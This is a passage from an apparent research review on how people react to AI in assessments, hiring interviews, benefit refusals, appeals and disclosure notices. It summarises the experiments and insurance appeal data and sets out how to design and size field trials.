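In the experiments described so far, people only reacted to a decider. People who expect AI to assess them may also change what they say, and so change the evidence used to make the decision.

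Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen and colleagues found that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought AI would assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated, on a seven-point scale, how analytically they would approach a task. They averaged 6.00 if AI was to assess them and 5.59 if a person was. They also expected AI to put more emphasis on analytical qualities than a person would (5.79 against 4.19).

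Another study included people who described themselves with nobody assessing them. They averaged 5.42, while people expecting a human assessor averaged 5.60 and those expecting AI averaged 5.85. So people adjusted their answers for both, but more than twice as much for AI.

People have nothing to lose when they state an attitude in an imagined application, so the researchers also tested the effect in a real one. They told 1,789 people, truthfully, that their performance on a task would determine whether they got into a paid pool of research participants. The task was to rank eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to between 10, if they took the top four places, and 26, if they took the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who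 expected a person, so those who expected an algorithm tended to rank the analytical qualities slightly higher.

Two further experiments tested whether beliefs about what AI values cause the change in how people present themselves. When people had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, they presented themselves much as they would to a human. When they had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they ranked analytical qualities lower than people facing a human assessor did. People therefore seem to adapt their self-presentation strategically, based on what they guess the assessor values.

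The belief that AI is analytical may fade as people get used to chatbots that discuss their feelings. If so, people might continue to adapt their behavior to AI but shift it in a different direction.

A third experiment described a mixed process, in which AI assessed the early stages and a person made the final decision. The median total was 18 with AI alone, 19 with the mixed process and 20 with a person alone. Promising a final human decision reduced the effect by about half.

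Goergen and colleagues estimated that if an employer required an analytical score above 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would pass only when they believed AI was assessing them. That figure depends on a cut-off the researchers chose, and an employer wouldn't normally hire on a single self-rating. People also give slightly different answers when they take the same questionnaire twice, so some would pass only once even if they believed the same assessor was used both times.

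Their evidence from a real hiring platform is weaker. They advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a site for freelancers, saying in one advert that AI would assess applications and in the other that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale where 7 means strongly analytical, and the average was 4.41 for those told AI would assess them and 4.02 for those told a human would. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. They also asked applicants outright whether they were analytical or intuitive, which may have prompted them to think about which answer an AI would prefer.

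*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) measured effort rather than how people described themselves. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. Half were truthfully told that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the other half that a graduate student would. People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT (251 characters against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They also seemed about twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted text.

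Among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse, whether people or a language model graded them. This doesn't show that they were worse overall, because the label also changed their length, and longer captions may have earned better grades. A fuller account would also report the total effect on quality.

A benefits agency could face a similar problem. If the warehouse worker knows that an AI agent is asking how far he can walk, he may give a distance but not mention that the pain keeps him awake. A caseworker who later reads the transcript would not learn about that symptom. Nobody has tested this with claimants, but a researcher could randomly assign them to an AI or a human interviewer and count how many of the relevant symptoms in their medical files they mention.

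### Seventy thousand job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to AI in a real process, run in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff for large firms. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The company randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

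Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test, so the experiment tested the effects of AI gathering the information. It can't show how applicants would respond if AI decided whom to hire.

Applicants in the first two groups received the same invitation, which came from a named recruiter and didn't mention AI. Applicants learned that they were talking to AI only when the agent introduced itself at the start of the call as "Anna", an AI recruiter. It said that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the final decision. About 5% then ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

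| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These percentages include everyone assigned to each interviewer, even people who hung up, so the comparison is fair. The AI group received 12% more offers in relative terms. A later version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

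The rise in offers is harder to explain. AI interviews were twice as likely to cover at least ten topics. Applicants may also have behaved differently with AI. They asked fewer questions and used fewer words such as "okay" and "mhm", though the agent's strict turn-taking could explain that. The recruiters knew which interviews AI had conducted and gave those slightly higher scores. The experiment changed the interviewer and what everyone knew about the interviewer at the same time, so it can't separate these causes the way an attribution experiment can.

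Applicants rated AI and human interviews as similarly fair. They found AI interviews less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination after them (3.3%, against 6.0% after human interviews). Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been less likely to answer. About 92% of applicants who received an offer after an AI interview accepted it, compared with 94% after a human interview. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of up to about three percentage points.

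### What the 78% chose

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer, but this figure doesn't isolate their preference for an interviewer. The page where they chose said that an AI call "can be scheduled at your convenience", while a human interview depended on the recruiter's availability, so applicants were also choosing between different waits. The page didn't say who would make the hiring decision.

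Convenience probably explains much of why so many applicants chose the AI interviewer. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Brian Jabarian calls the AI's availability one of the key reasons. Applicants' attitudes to AI seem to have mattered less. Among those who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. Even people who think AI will harm them may choose it to finish the interview sooner.

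How the company asked could also have influenced people. At its recruitment centres, where a human recruiter asked, 69% chose AI, compared with 82% of people who applied online. If online applicants didn't choose in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some may have found it easier to carry on with the call. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who asked.

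Applicants can also choose strategically. Those who chose AI scored slightly lower on the language test (3.14 out of 6, against 3.37) and on the analytical test. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and Pëllum Reshidi used the same experiment to model what happens if employers treat the choice as a sign of ability. In their model, weaker applicants are worse off than under random assignment. Once applicants realise this, some may pick a human just to look confident, so the choice no longer shows their preference.

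A better test of preference would offer the same appointment times for the AI and human interviewers and tell applicants on the page that a person makes the decision either way. Researchers could then randomly add a delay of one, three or seven days to the human interview. The delay at which half the applicants choose the AI would show how much they value talking to a person.

### From imagined decisions to real ones

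British participants slightly preferred public servants even when AI was equally fast and accurate, while most of the Filipino applicants chose AI. These results are compatible because the settings differed. AI decided whether people got money to live on in the welfare surveys, whereas in the recruitment experiment it asked the questions and a person decided. The applicants also got earlier interviews and were looking for entry-level jobs in a market where people often apply to several recruiters at once. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that studying one provider, one labour market and one type of job limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

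Imagined cases can exaggerate the effect of a label because they contain so little other information. A participant who reads three sentences, one of which says that an algorithm decided, will naturally assume the researcher wants her to think about that. A real applicant is also thinking about the salary, the night shifts and whether the phone connection will hold.

Vignette experiments can also understate a label's effect, because the participants have nothing at stake. A participant who calmly accepts an algorithm's decision about a fictional loan might be furious if a real refusal made her lose a house. The size of the effect in a vignette experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in a real service, and even the direction may be wrong.

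In real settings, people who depend on an institution may give polite answers because they fear that complaints will count against them. Jabarian and Henkel checked for this by randomly sending some survey invitations straight after the interview and others after the final hiring decision. The answers were similar, which is reassuring, although people who hoped to apply again might have been polite at both times.

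An agency could test how well imagined reactions predict real ones by asking a random half of new claimants, when they apply, whether they would rather have a person or an AI conduct their interview. Weeks later, it would offer all the claimants that choice, with equal waiting times. The agency could then compare each person's earlier answer with their later choice to see how often people do what they predicted. It could also compare the choices of the two halves to see whether asking the hypothetical question had changed what people chose.

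## Testing whether people appeal AI decisions more or less often

People who believe that AI refused them might appeal more often, because they expect a machine to make mistakes, or less often, because they see no point in arguing with one. Researchers have asked people what they would do about an imagined refusal, and published figures show how many real insurance denials people appeal. Neither shows whether believing that AI made the decision causes people to file appeals they wouldn't otherwise have filed.

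### Wanting, saying, filing and winning

A researcher has to measure separately whether the warehouse worker wants to appeal, tells an interviewer that he will, files within his 30 days, and wins, because none of these guarantees the next. Most experiments measure what people say they would do, which takes a few seconds to answer, while a real appeal can take weeks of chasing a surgeon's office for a report.

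Filing and winning come at the end of a longer chain. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims (all the numbers here are invented).

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses the claim | | 1,000 |
| The claimant reads and understands the letter | 90% | 900 |
| She thinks the refusal is wrong | 67% | 600 |
| She wants to appeal | 50% | 300 |
| She files in time | 40% | 120 |
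| The reviewer overturns the refusal | 70% | 84 |

The agency corrects 84 of its 1,000 mistakes. The other 916 stand, 880 because nobody appealed and only 36 because a reviewer upheld a wrong refusal. Even if reviewers made no errors, the agency would correct only 120 mistakes.

A belief about AI could affect several steps of the appeal process. Suppose claimants who believe that a model refused them are more likely to think the refusal is wrong (80% instead of 67%), but those who want to appeal are less likely to file (30% instead of 40%), perhaps because they doubt that anyone will read the appeal. Then 720 think the refusal is wrong, 360 want to appeal, 108 file and about 76 win. A researcher who asked only about attitudes would report that the belief makes people more willing to appeal, even though the agency would correct fewer mistakes.

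### RAND's experiment on legal action

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, tested the middle of this chain for RAND, an American research organisation. They gave 5,000 people in the United States two vignettes. In the first, a well-qualified job seeker sends in a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. The rejection isn't clearly a mistake, since employers often turn down good candidates. In the second, the state flags an eligible worker's application for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and denies it, which is clearly a mistake.

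The second story resembles real cases. Treyger and colleagues describe MiDAS, an automated system in Michigan that produced thousands of wrong fraud findings between 2013 and 2015.

For each story, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of two nearly identical versions, in which either an AI algorithm or human staff had made the assessment. People then rated how fair the process was, imagined being the applicant and said how likely they were to take various actions, including joining a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group).

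In the table, the last four columns cover only the people who judged the process unfair.

| Story and decider | Judged the process unfair | Likely to do nothing | Likely to complain or appeal | Likely to sue | Likely to join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, AI | 65.3% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Hiring, human | 23.4% | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefits, AI | 70.0% | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
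| Benefits, human | 41.5% | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

The AI label strongly affected judgments of fairness but only slightly affected people's stated willingness to act. In the hiring story, the only statistically significant difference in action was in joining a class action. In the benefits story, people who blamed an unfair AI process were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to say they would complain or appeal, and 8.8 points less likely to say they would do nothing.

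These answers are rough because people rated each action separately, and some said they were likely both to do nothing and to do something. In the AI version of the benefits story, 23.8% and 87.2% add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have given both answers.

The hiring result also doesn't rule out an effect of the label on appeals. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 7 points, which includes an effect as large as the one in the benefits story.

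The researchers also asked respondents to identify who had made the decision, and replaced those who failed the attention checks. The results therefore describe people who had noticed the label, whereas many real claimants skim their letters.

### Why harsher judgments barely changed the willingness to act

People judged AI harshly mainly because they expected it to be inaccurate. In the benefits story, 72% of those who read about AI agreed that the process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% of those who read about human staff. The AI group was also more likely to say that the process wasn't transparent (60% against 46%), but the two groups hardly differed in how much they suspected bias.

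Everyone read the hiring story first, which accounts for part of the fairness gap in the benefits story. People who had already read about AI rejecting a job seeker judged AI more harshly the second time. Among those whose first story involved human staff, the gap was still large, at 25 points instead of 28.

The figures on action cover only people who had already judged the process unfair, which is why they seem to contradict all this. That group included 1,593 of the 2,440 people who read about AI hiring but only 600 of the 2,560 who read about human hiring. The main effect of the AI label was to make many more people judge the process unfair. Those who did were about equally willing to act whether AI or a human had made the decision.

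Multiplying the two steps gives a different picture:

share who judge it unfair and would appeal = share who judge it unfair × share of those who would appeal

For hiring, 32% of everyone who read about AI felt aggrieved and said they would complain or appeal, compared with 11% of everyone who read about human staff. For benefits, the shares were 61% and 33%. The AI label therefore roughly tripled the share for hiring and roughly doubled it for benefits.

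That still isn't the label's effect on appeals, because people who think a process is fair may appeal too. The benefits applicant met the requirements, so someone could reasonably think that the staff followed a fair procedure but made a mistake and should look again. If everyone in the human group who hadn't called the process unfair would have appealed, that group's total would be 92%, well above the 61% in the AI group who both felt aggrieved and would appeal. This assumption is extreme, but the published figures don't rule it out. Treyger and colleagues seem to have asked all 5,000 people whether they would appeal, so they could probably show the label's effect by also publishing the answers of people who hadn't called the process unfair.

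Comparing only the people who called the process unfair also undoes some of the randomisation. People are less likely to call a human process unfair, so those who did may have been unusually distrustful or ready to complain. If so, comparing them with the larger AI group, whose members were less inclined to complain, understates how much the AI label increases willingness to act.

Whether people would complain or appeal depended far more on what was at stake than on whether an AI or a human decided. Among people who judged the process unfair, 46% to 49% would do so over the job and 80% to 87% over the benefit. Among those who would do nothing, most in the hiring story said the harm wasn't serious enough (84% in the AI group and 88% in the human group), compared with only about a tenth in the benefits story.

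Legal scholars have worried that people won't challenge an algorithm because they can't work out whom to blame. Treyger and colleagues collected too few answers to support any conclusion about this. Among people who chose not to act in the benefits story, 15% of the AI group said it was hard to tell who was to blame, compared with 27% of the human group. That difference is the opposite of what the scholars feared, but so few people gave reasons that Treyger and colleagues put the figures in an appendix. The human group's percentages are all consistent with a total of just 44 people.

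### Wanting the right to appeal

People may value a right to appeal even if they never use it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) measured this with a conjoint experiment on 1,919 American job seekers. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of each system, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

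| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human will look again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
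| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Involving a human in the decision increased the chance by 27 points on average, about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. Offering an appeal increased it a little over half as much, and an audit about a quarter as much. An audit may reveal that a system treats a group badly, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant any action to take.

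If applicants value appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them more when mistakes are common. Suppose they expect appeals to fix half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would then overturn the rejections of five if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and of 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. People valued a cut of 20 percentage points in the error rate at 28.5 points. At that rate, an appeal should be worth about 7 points in the accurate system and 21 in the inaccurate one.

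Wang and colleagues found no such increase. In an equivalence test, the value of an appeal changed by less than 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates. By the same rough calculation, a change that small fits the error-correction account only if people expect appeals to fix at most about one in ten wrongful rejections. Correcting errors would then explain only a few of the 15.6 points.

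The researchers suggest that people value an appeal partly as a way of being treated with respect. They also mention other explanations their design can't exclude. Applicants may lose faith in an employer's appeals as its error rate rises, or may assume a system with an appeal makes fewer mistakes than the stated rate.

A more mundane possibility is that people didn't do the arithmetic. The average payment was £0.84, at about £10.22 an hour, so a typical respondent spent roughly five minutes on eight comparisons, 16 ratings and some further questions. Someone working at that speed might simply prefer the system with more features marked "Available". Consistent with this, people slightly preferred AI that only makes suggestions to AI that screens applications first, and the preference was the same at every error rate. The choice should matter more when the AI makes more mistakes, because a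 human sees every application in the first arrangement but doesn't see the ones the AI rejects in the second.

Unlike real applicants, participants in this experiment also didn't have to spend time on an appeal, wait for the answer or risk failing again. The 15.6 points therefore can't be used to predict how many real applicants would appeal.

### What people want from the reviewer

Most people prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that this is because people think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire to control their own lives more strongly preferred a human reviewer. Participants cared about interacting with the reviewer because it gave them a chance to persuade the reviewer and make sure the reviewer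 understood them.

A claimant who hopes to sway the reviewer wants a favourable answer, which may not be the correct one. A preference for human reviewers is therefore poor evidence that people expect humans to be more accurate.

It also helps to explain an earlier result. Wang and colleagues report that rejected borrowers in a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to who carried it out. If people mainly want to be heard, a person who silently rereads the file offers them little. The warehouse worker might prefer a phone call within a week to a written human review that takes four months. A researcher could test this by varying three features separately: whether the reviewer is a person, whether the claimant can speak to them, and how long the review takes.

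A human supervisor who has no contact with the applicant may do little to make a decision seem fairer. Wang and colleagues describe a loan experiment (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*) in which people valued explanations and the ability to contest the decision, but adding a human supervisor didn't affect how fair they thought the decision was. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, the human made the decision. An institution that promises human oversight may therefore get much less credit for it than Wang's 27 points would suggest.

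Participants in policy debates have mostly assumed that existing appeal routes will work for AI decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found that people proposed the same routes for algorithmic decisions as for human ones, such as complaints, ombudsmen and administrative review. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch human errors would suit algorithmic ones. For instance, if a model has misread the same kind of hospital form in 4,000 cases, an ordinary appeal corrects the error only for the people who file one.

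### An experiment in which appeals didn't help

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several designs for appealing automated content moderation decisions on social media. They asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were, and how much control they felt they had. None of the designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

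People can want a right to appeal and still feel no better about a refusal because they have one, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Wang's finding that job seekers clearly wanted an appeal. The job seekers were choosing between systems before anything had happened to them, and could see that only one offered an appeal, whereas the social media users were reacting to an unfavourable decision. Mentioning redress had no measurable effect in the British welfare survey either.

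The ratings are also weak evidence of whether people will appeal. Someone who thinks a decision is unfair may appeal even if they expect it to change nothing, because filing takes two minutes.

The users' written objections are more useful to an agency. They contested the decision itself, the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only confirm or reverse one decision cannot answer most of these objections. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports follow-up workshops that asked users to design improvements. Their ideas centred on representation, better communication and compassion.

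### How often people appeal insurance denials

Insurance offers some of the best records of real appeals. KFF, an American health policy organisation, publishes figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests that doctors and patients made that year. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

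That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Insurers reversed roughly 9% of all their denials after an appeal, and about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

Appeals are rarer still in plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In 2024, insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, which are requests to pay for care, and patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of those denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed. Patients who lose can then request an outside review, but KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* counts only 5,881 such requests, about 4% of the upheld denials.

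The success rate of appeals can overstate how many denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some succeed because they send documents that were missing the first time. If every unappealed Medicare Advantage denial was correct, about 9% of denials were wrong, but if the unappealed ones were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 81% were. To narrow that range, an independent clinician would have to review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

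Success rates also vary between types of insurance. In newer figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, insurers overturned 67% of appealed prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. KFF warns that these data are difficult to interpret, so the lower figure for Medicare Advantage may not be a real drop from 81%.

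The insurance figures suggest that people may appeal much less often than they say they would. In RAND's benefits story, at least 80% of the aggrieved respondents said they were likely to complain or appeal, while the insurance figure was 11.5%. The two groups aren't comparable, since many patients accept a denial or get a different treatment, but the gap is a good reason not to use survey answers to predict how many people will appeal.

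### Why the records can't isolate a belief about AI

Nobody seems to have published appeal rates for real automated decisions alongside those for comparable human ones. KFF's totals don't separate denials by who or what made them. Even if an insurer published that split, it would be hard to interpret because AI and staff usually handle different cases.

Suppose the benefits agency sends most small claims to its model and most large ones to caseworkers. People appeal 5% of refusals on small claims and 20% on large ones, whether the model or a caseworker made the decision.

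| | Small claims | Large claims | Overall appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | 90% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Caseworkers' refusals | 10% | 90% | 18.5% |

Claimants appear to appeal the caseworkers' refusals almost three times as often as the model's, although who decided the claim has no effect on whether anyone appeals. The agency could correct for the size of the claim, but it would also have to correct for the strength of the evidence, the clarity of the letter and how often each decider is wrong. If the model makes more mistakes than the caseworkers, people may appeal its refusals more often for that reason alone.

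Even perfectly matched cases would show only the effect of actual automation, and few claimants know how much of their decision was automated. Keith Magnuson's doctors had already challenged his refusal before he learned that AI was involved. In health insurance, the doctor's office often files the appeal, so the patient's belief may not be the one that matters.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. KFF reports that the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. Growing suspicion of AI could have contributed, but the share stopped rising after it reached 11.7% in 2023, while public attention to AI kept growing. KFF also notes in its marketplace analysis that AI tools may help patients and doctors to appeal, which could increase the number of appeals even if no one believed that AI had made the decision.

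### Counting appeals in a field experiment

To measure the effect of the belief, an agency would have to change what a random group of refused claimants believe, without lying to them, and then count who files. It would need a lot of claimants, because so few people appeal. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

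where p₁ and p₂ are the two appeal rates. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, the agency would need about 14,700 refused claimants in each group. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need only about 680. If the new information changes the beliefs of only half the people who receive it, the number needed roughly quadruples.

The agency should count successful appeals per refused claimant rather than per appeal. Suppose that in one group 100 of every 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 60 win, while in a second group, whose members believe that an AI decided their claims, 140 appeal and 70 win. Ten more people per 1,000 got their refusals reversed in the second group, but its success rate per appeal is lower, at 50% rather than 60%, which could be misread as a sign that the belief encourages hopeless appeals.

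Researchers should also read the appeals. A claimant who believes that a model refused her claim may fill the form with objections to automation, as some of the social media users did, and leave out the medical evidence that would have won her case. The study would count her appeal, but the reviewer would have no new evidence to consider. A researcher who doesn't know which group each claimant was in could record whether each appeal contains new evidence and whether it asks for something the reviewer has the power to grant.

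## Testing what a disclosure notice does

Keith Magnuson learned about the AI only at his third refusal. If the first letter had included a notice about it, he might have asked sooner whether anyone had read his records, or he might have skipped the notice. An agency can find out which reaction is more common by adding the notice to a random half of its letters and comparing what the two groups of recipients do.

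### Setting up the trial

Suppose the warehouse worker's agency adds this to half of its refusal letters: "Our software assessed your claim and marked it for refusal. A member of staff confirmed this." The rest of the letter, the deadline and the appeal procedure stay the same, so any difference in appeals beyond chance must be due to the added text. The trial should include only claims that the software marked for refusal, because the text would be false for the others. If the law already requires a notice, one group can get the usual wording and the other a more prominent version.

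If staff or software have information about who saw the notice, they may treat those people differently. The agency should therefore hide the version of the letter from the staff who review appeals. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) took the same precaution with software by never sending the server that ran their chatbot information about which notice a participant had seen.

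Randomising people rather than days is also important. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which an AI phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half the customers, the AI adds a sentence explaining why it is calling instead of a person, such as that they will get an earlier appointment. The plan covers 8,000 customers, but according to the registry entry, everyone due for a call on a given day goes into the same group. With 26 days of calls, the trial would in effect compare about 13 days with 13 others, and a network fault on one day could spoil some 300 calls in a single group. The entry contains no results yet.

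The main outcome should be something people do, such as filing an appeal, asking for a person or hanging up. The analysis has to include everyone assigned to each group, even people who hang up as soon as they hear the notice.

Finally, the researcher needs to find out who noticed the disclosure. She should ask only after the appeal deadline, because the question itself tells people about AI. She should also ask the group that received no notice, since some of them will remember one anyway. In *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024), 194 people chatted about a food order with either "Sara from Yummy to Eat" or "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat". Only 24% of those who saw the chatbot version recalled it correctly, and 5% of the others thought they had seen it. The difference of 19 percentage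 points is probably a better estimate than 24% of how many people noticed the word "chatbot", though some may have noticed it and then forgotten.

### Sending a notice and noticing it

Suppose 10% of refused claimants appeal when the letter doesn't mention AI, and 18% of those who register the notice do. If only 25% register it, the appeal rate among everyone who receives it is

0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 10% = 12%

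The effect of sending the notice is 2 percentage points, while the effect on people who register it is 8. An agency deciding whether to add the line to its letters needs the 2-point figure, because it can't make people read them. Researchers studying whether knowing that AI was involved changes appeals need the 8-point figure.

The trial must be much larger if few recipients register the notice. If only a quarter do, and the rate rises from 10% to 12%, detecting the rise with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 3,800 people per group. If everyone registered the notice, the rate would rise to 18%, and about 290 per group would be enough. An agency that planned for 290 but reached only a quarter of its readers would detect the effect about 12% of the time, and would probably conclude that notices do nothing. Making the notice harder to miss is cheaper than finding thousands more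 claimants, and if half the recipients registered it, the trial would need about 1,030 per group.

Comparing recipients who remember the notice with those who don't can show an effect where there is none. Suppose a quarter of claimants read letters carefully and would appeal 16% of the time with or without a notice, while everyone else would appeal 8% of the time. If the careful readers are the ones who remember the notice, it will seem to raise appeals by 8 points even though it has no effect.

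A better method keeps the random groups intact and uses the same division as for labels in attribution experiments, which here gives 2 / 0.25, or 8 points. The margin of error also grows fourfold, so an interval from 0 to 4 points for the effect of sending the notice becomes 0 to 16 for the effect of registering it. The result would be wrong if, for example, the extra lines pushed the appeal instructions onto a second page that some claimants never turn to.

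### Two experiments on phone calls

Field experiments on company calls to customers or drivers have produced very different results. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the customers came from a financial services company, and the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the beginning of the conversation, after the conversation, after a purchase or not at all. Chatbots that didn't disclose this sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

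In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to calls from YunYou Freight's voice chatbot. YunYou Freight is a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot introduced itself as AI. They were more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*.

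Luo's 79.7% is a relative fall, so if 20% of customers had bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about 4% would have bought from the disclosed one. The figure for drivers is in percentage points. Their response rate fell by 11.1 points from about 85%, according to Xu and colleagues' *Online Appendix*, which is a relative fall of about 13%.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The outcome closest to a purchase is whether a driver showed interest in taking the load, and disclosure had no detectable effect on that. The estimate, for the same drivers as the figure for responses, was a rise of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 4). The drivers who hung up may therefore have been mostly those who wouldn't have taken the load anyway. The gap between the experiments is even wider on this most comparable outcome than the gap between 79.7% and 11%.

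The calls' different purposes are a likely reason. Luo's chatbot made sales calls, and a customer who hears that a machine is calling has an easy excuse to hang up. YunYou's offered drivers paid work. A driver who wants a load to Wuhan has little reason to care who reads out the details, and the script promised that someone would discuss the price later. Drivers on the platform may also have been more used to such calls.

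The exact wording of the notice might explain the gap, but its timing can't, because both figures come from disclosure at the start of the call. YunYou's chatbot called itself "an AI customer service" and then, in its next turn, "the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics", the same phrase it used in the undisclosed version. A driver who caught only the second phrase could easily have thought he was talking to a person.

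Growing familiarity with AI could explain part of the difference between the results published in 2019 and 2026, since Luo's customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. But YunYou had finished the experiment published in 2026, and started using its results, by December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out. Neither experiment shows how people would respond to such a call now.

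The warehouse worker resembles the drivers more than the sales customers, because he wants what the caller can give him. But he might lose his benefit if he ends an interview with the agency's AI, whereas a driver who hangs up misses one load. The agency should therefore count interviews that claimants abandon as a possible harm of the notice, and check whether those claimants later reach a caseworker.

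Xu and colleagues also tried making the chatbot sound more human, with hesitations such as "that, uh". Drivers responded more often and showed more interest in the loads. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes the benefit as similar with or without disclosure, which is true for interest in loads but not for responses. Among chatbots that used both hesitations and interjections, the one that disclosed it was AI had a response rate about 5.5 points lower than the one that didn't, roughly half the drop seen without human-like speech. Human-like speech is a doubtful solution for a benefits agency, because anyone who misses the notice will find it harder to tell that the caller is AI.

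### Trust in people who disclose AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less for admitting to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), they report that trust fell in all of them. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Trust fell by 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use and by 20% for graphic designers who disclosed it.

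Grading is the closest of these cases to an AI-mediated decision, since it is a judgement about the person who receives it. However, these experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, and a claimant may feel differently about an agency than about a professor who seems to have skipped some work. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to people seeing AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job. If so, the drop should shrink as AI becomes normal in that job. It was smaller, though still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

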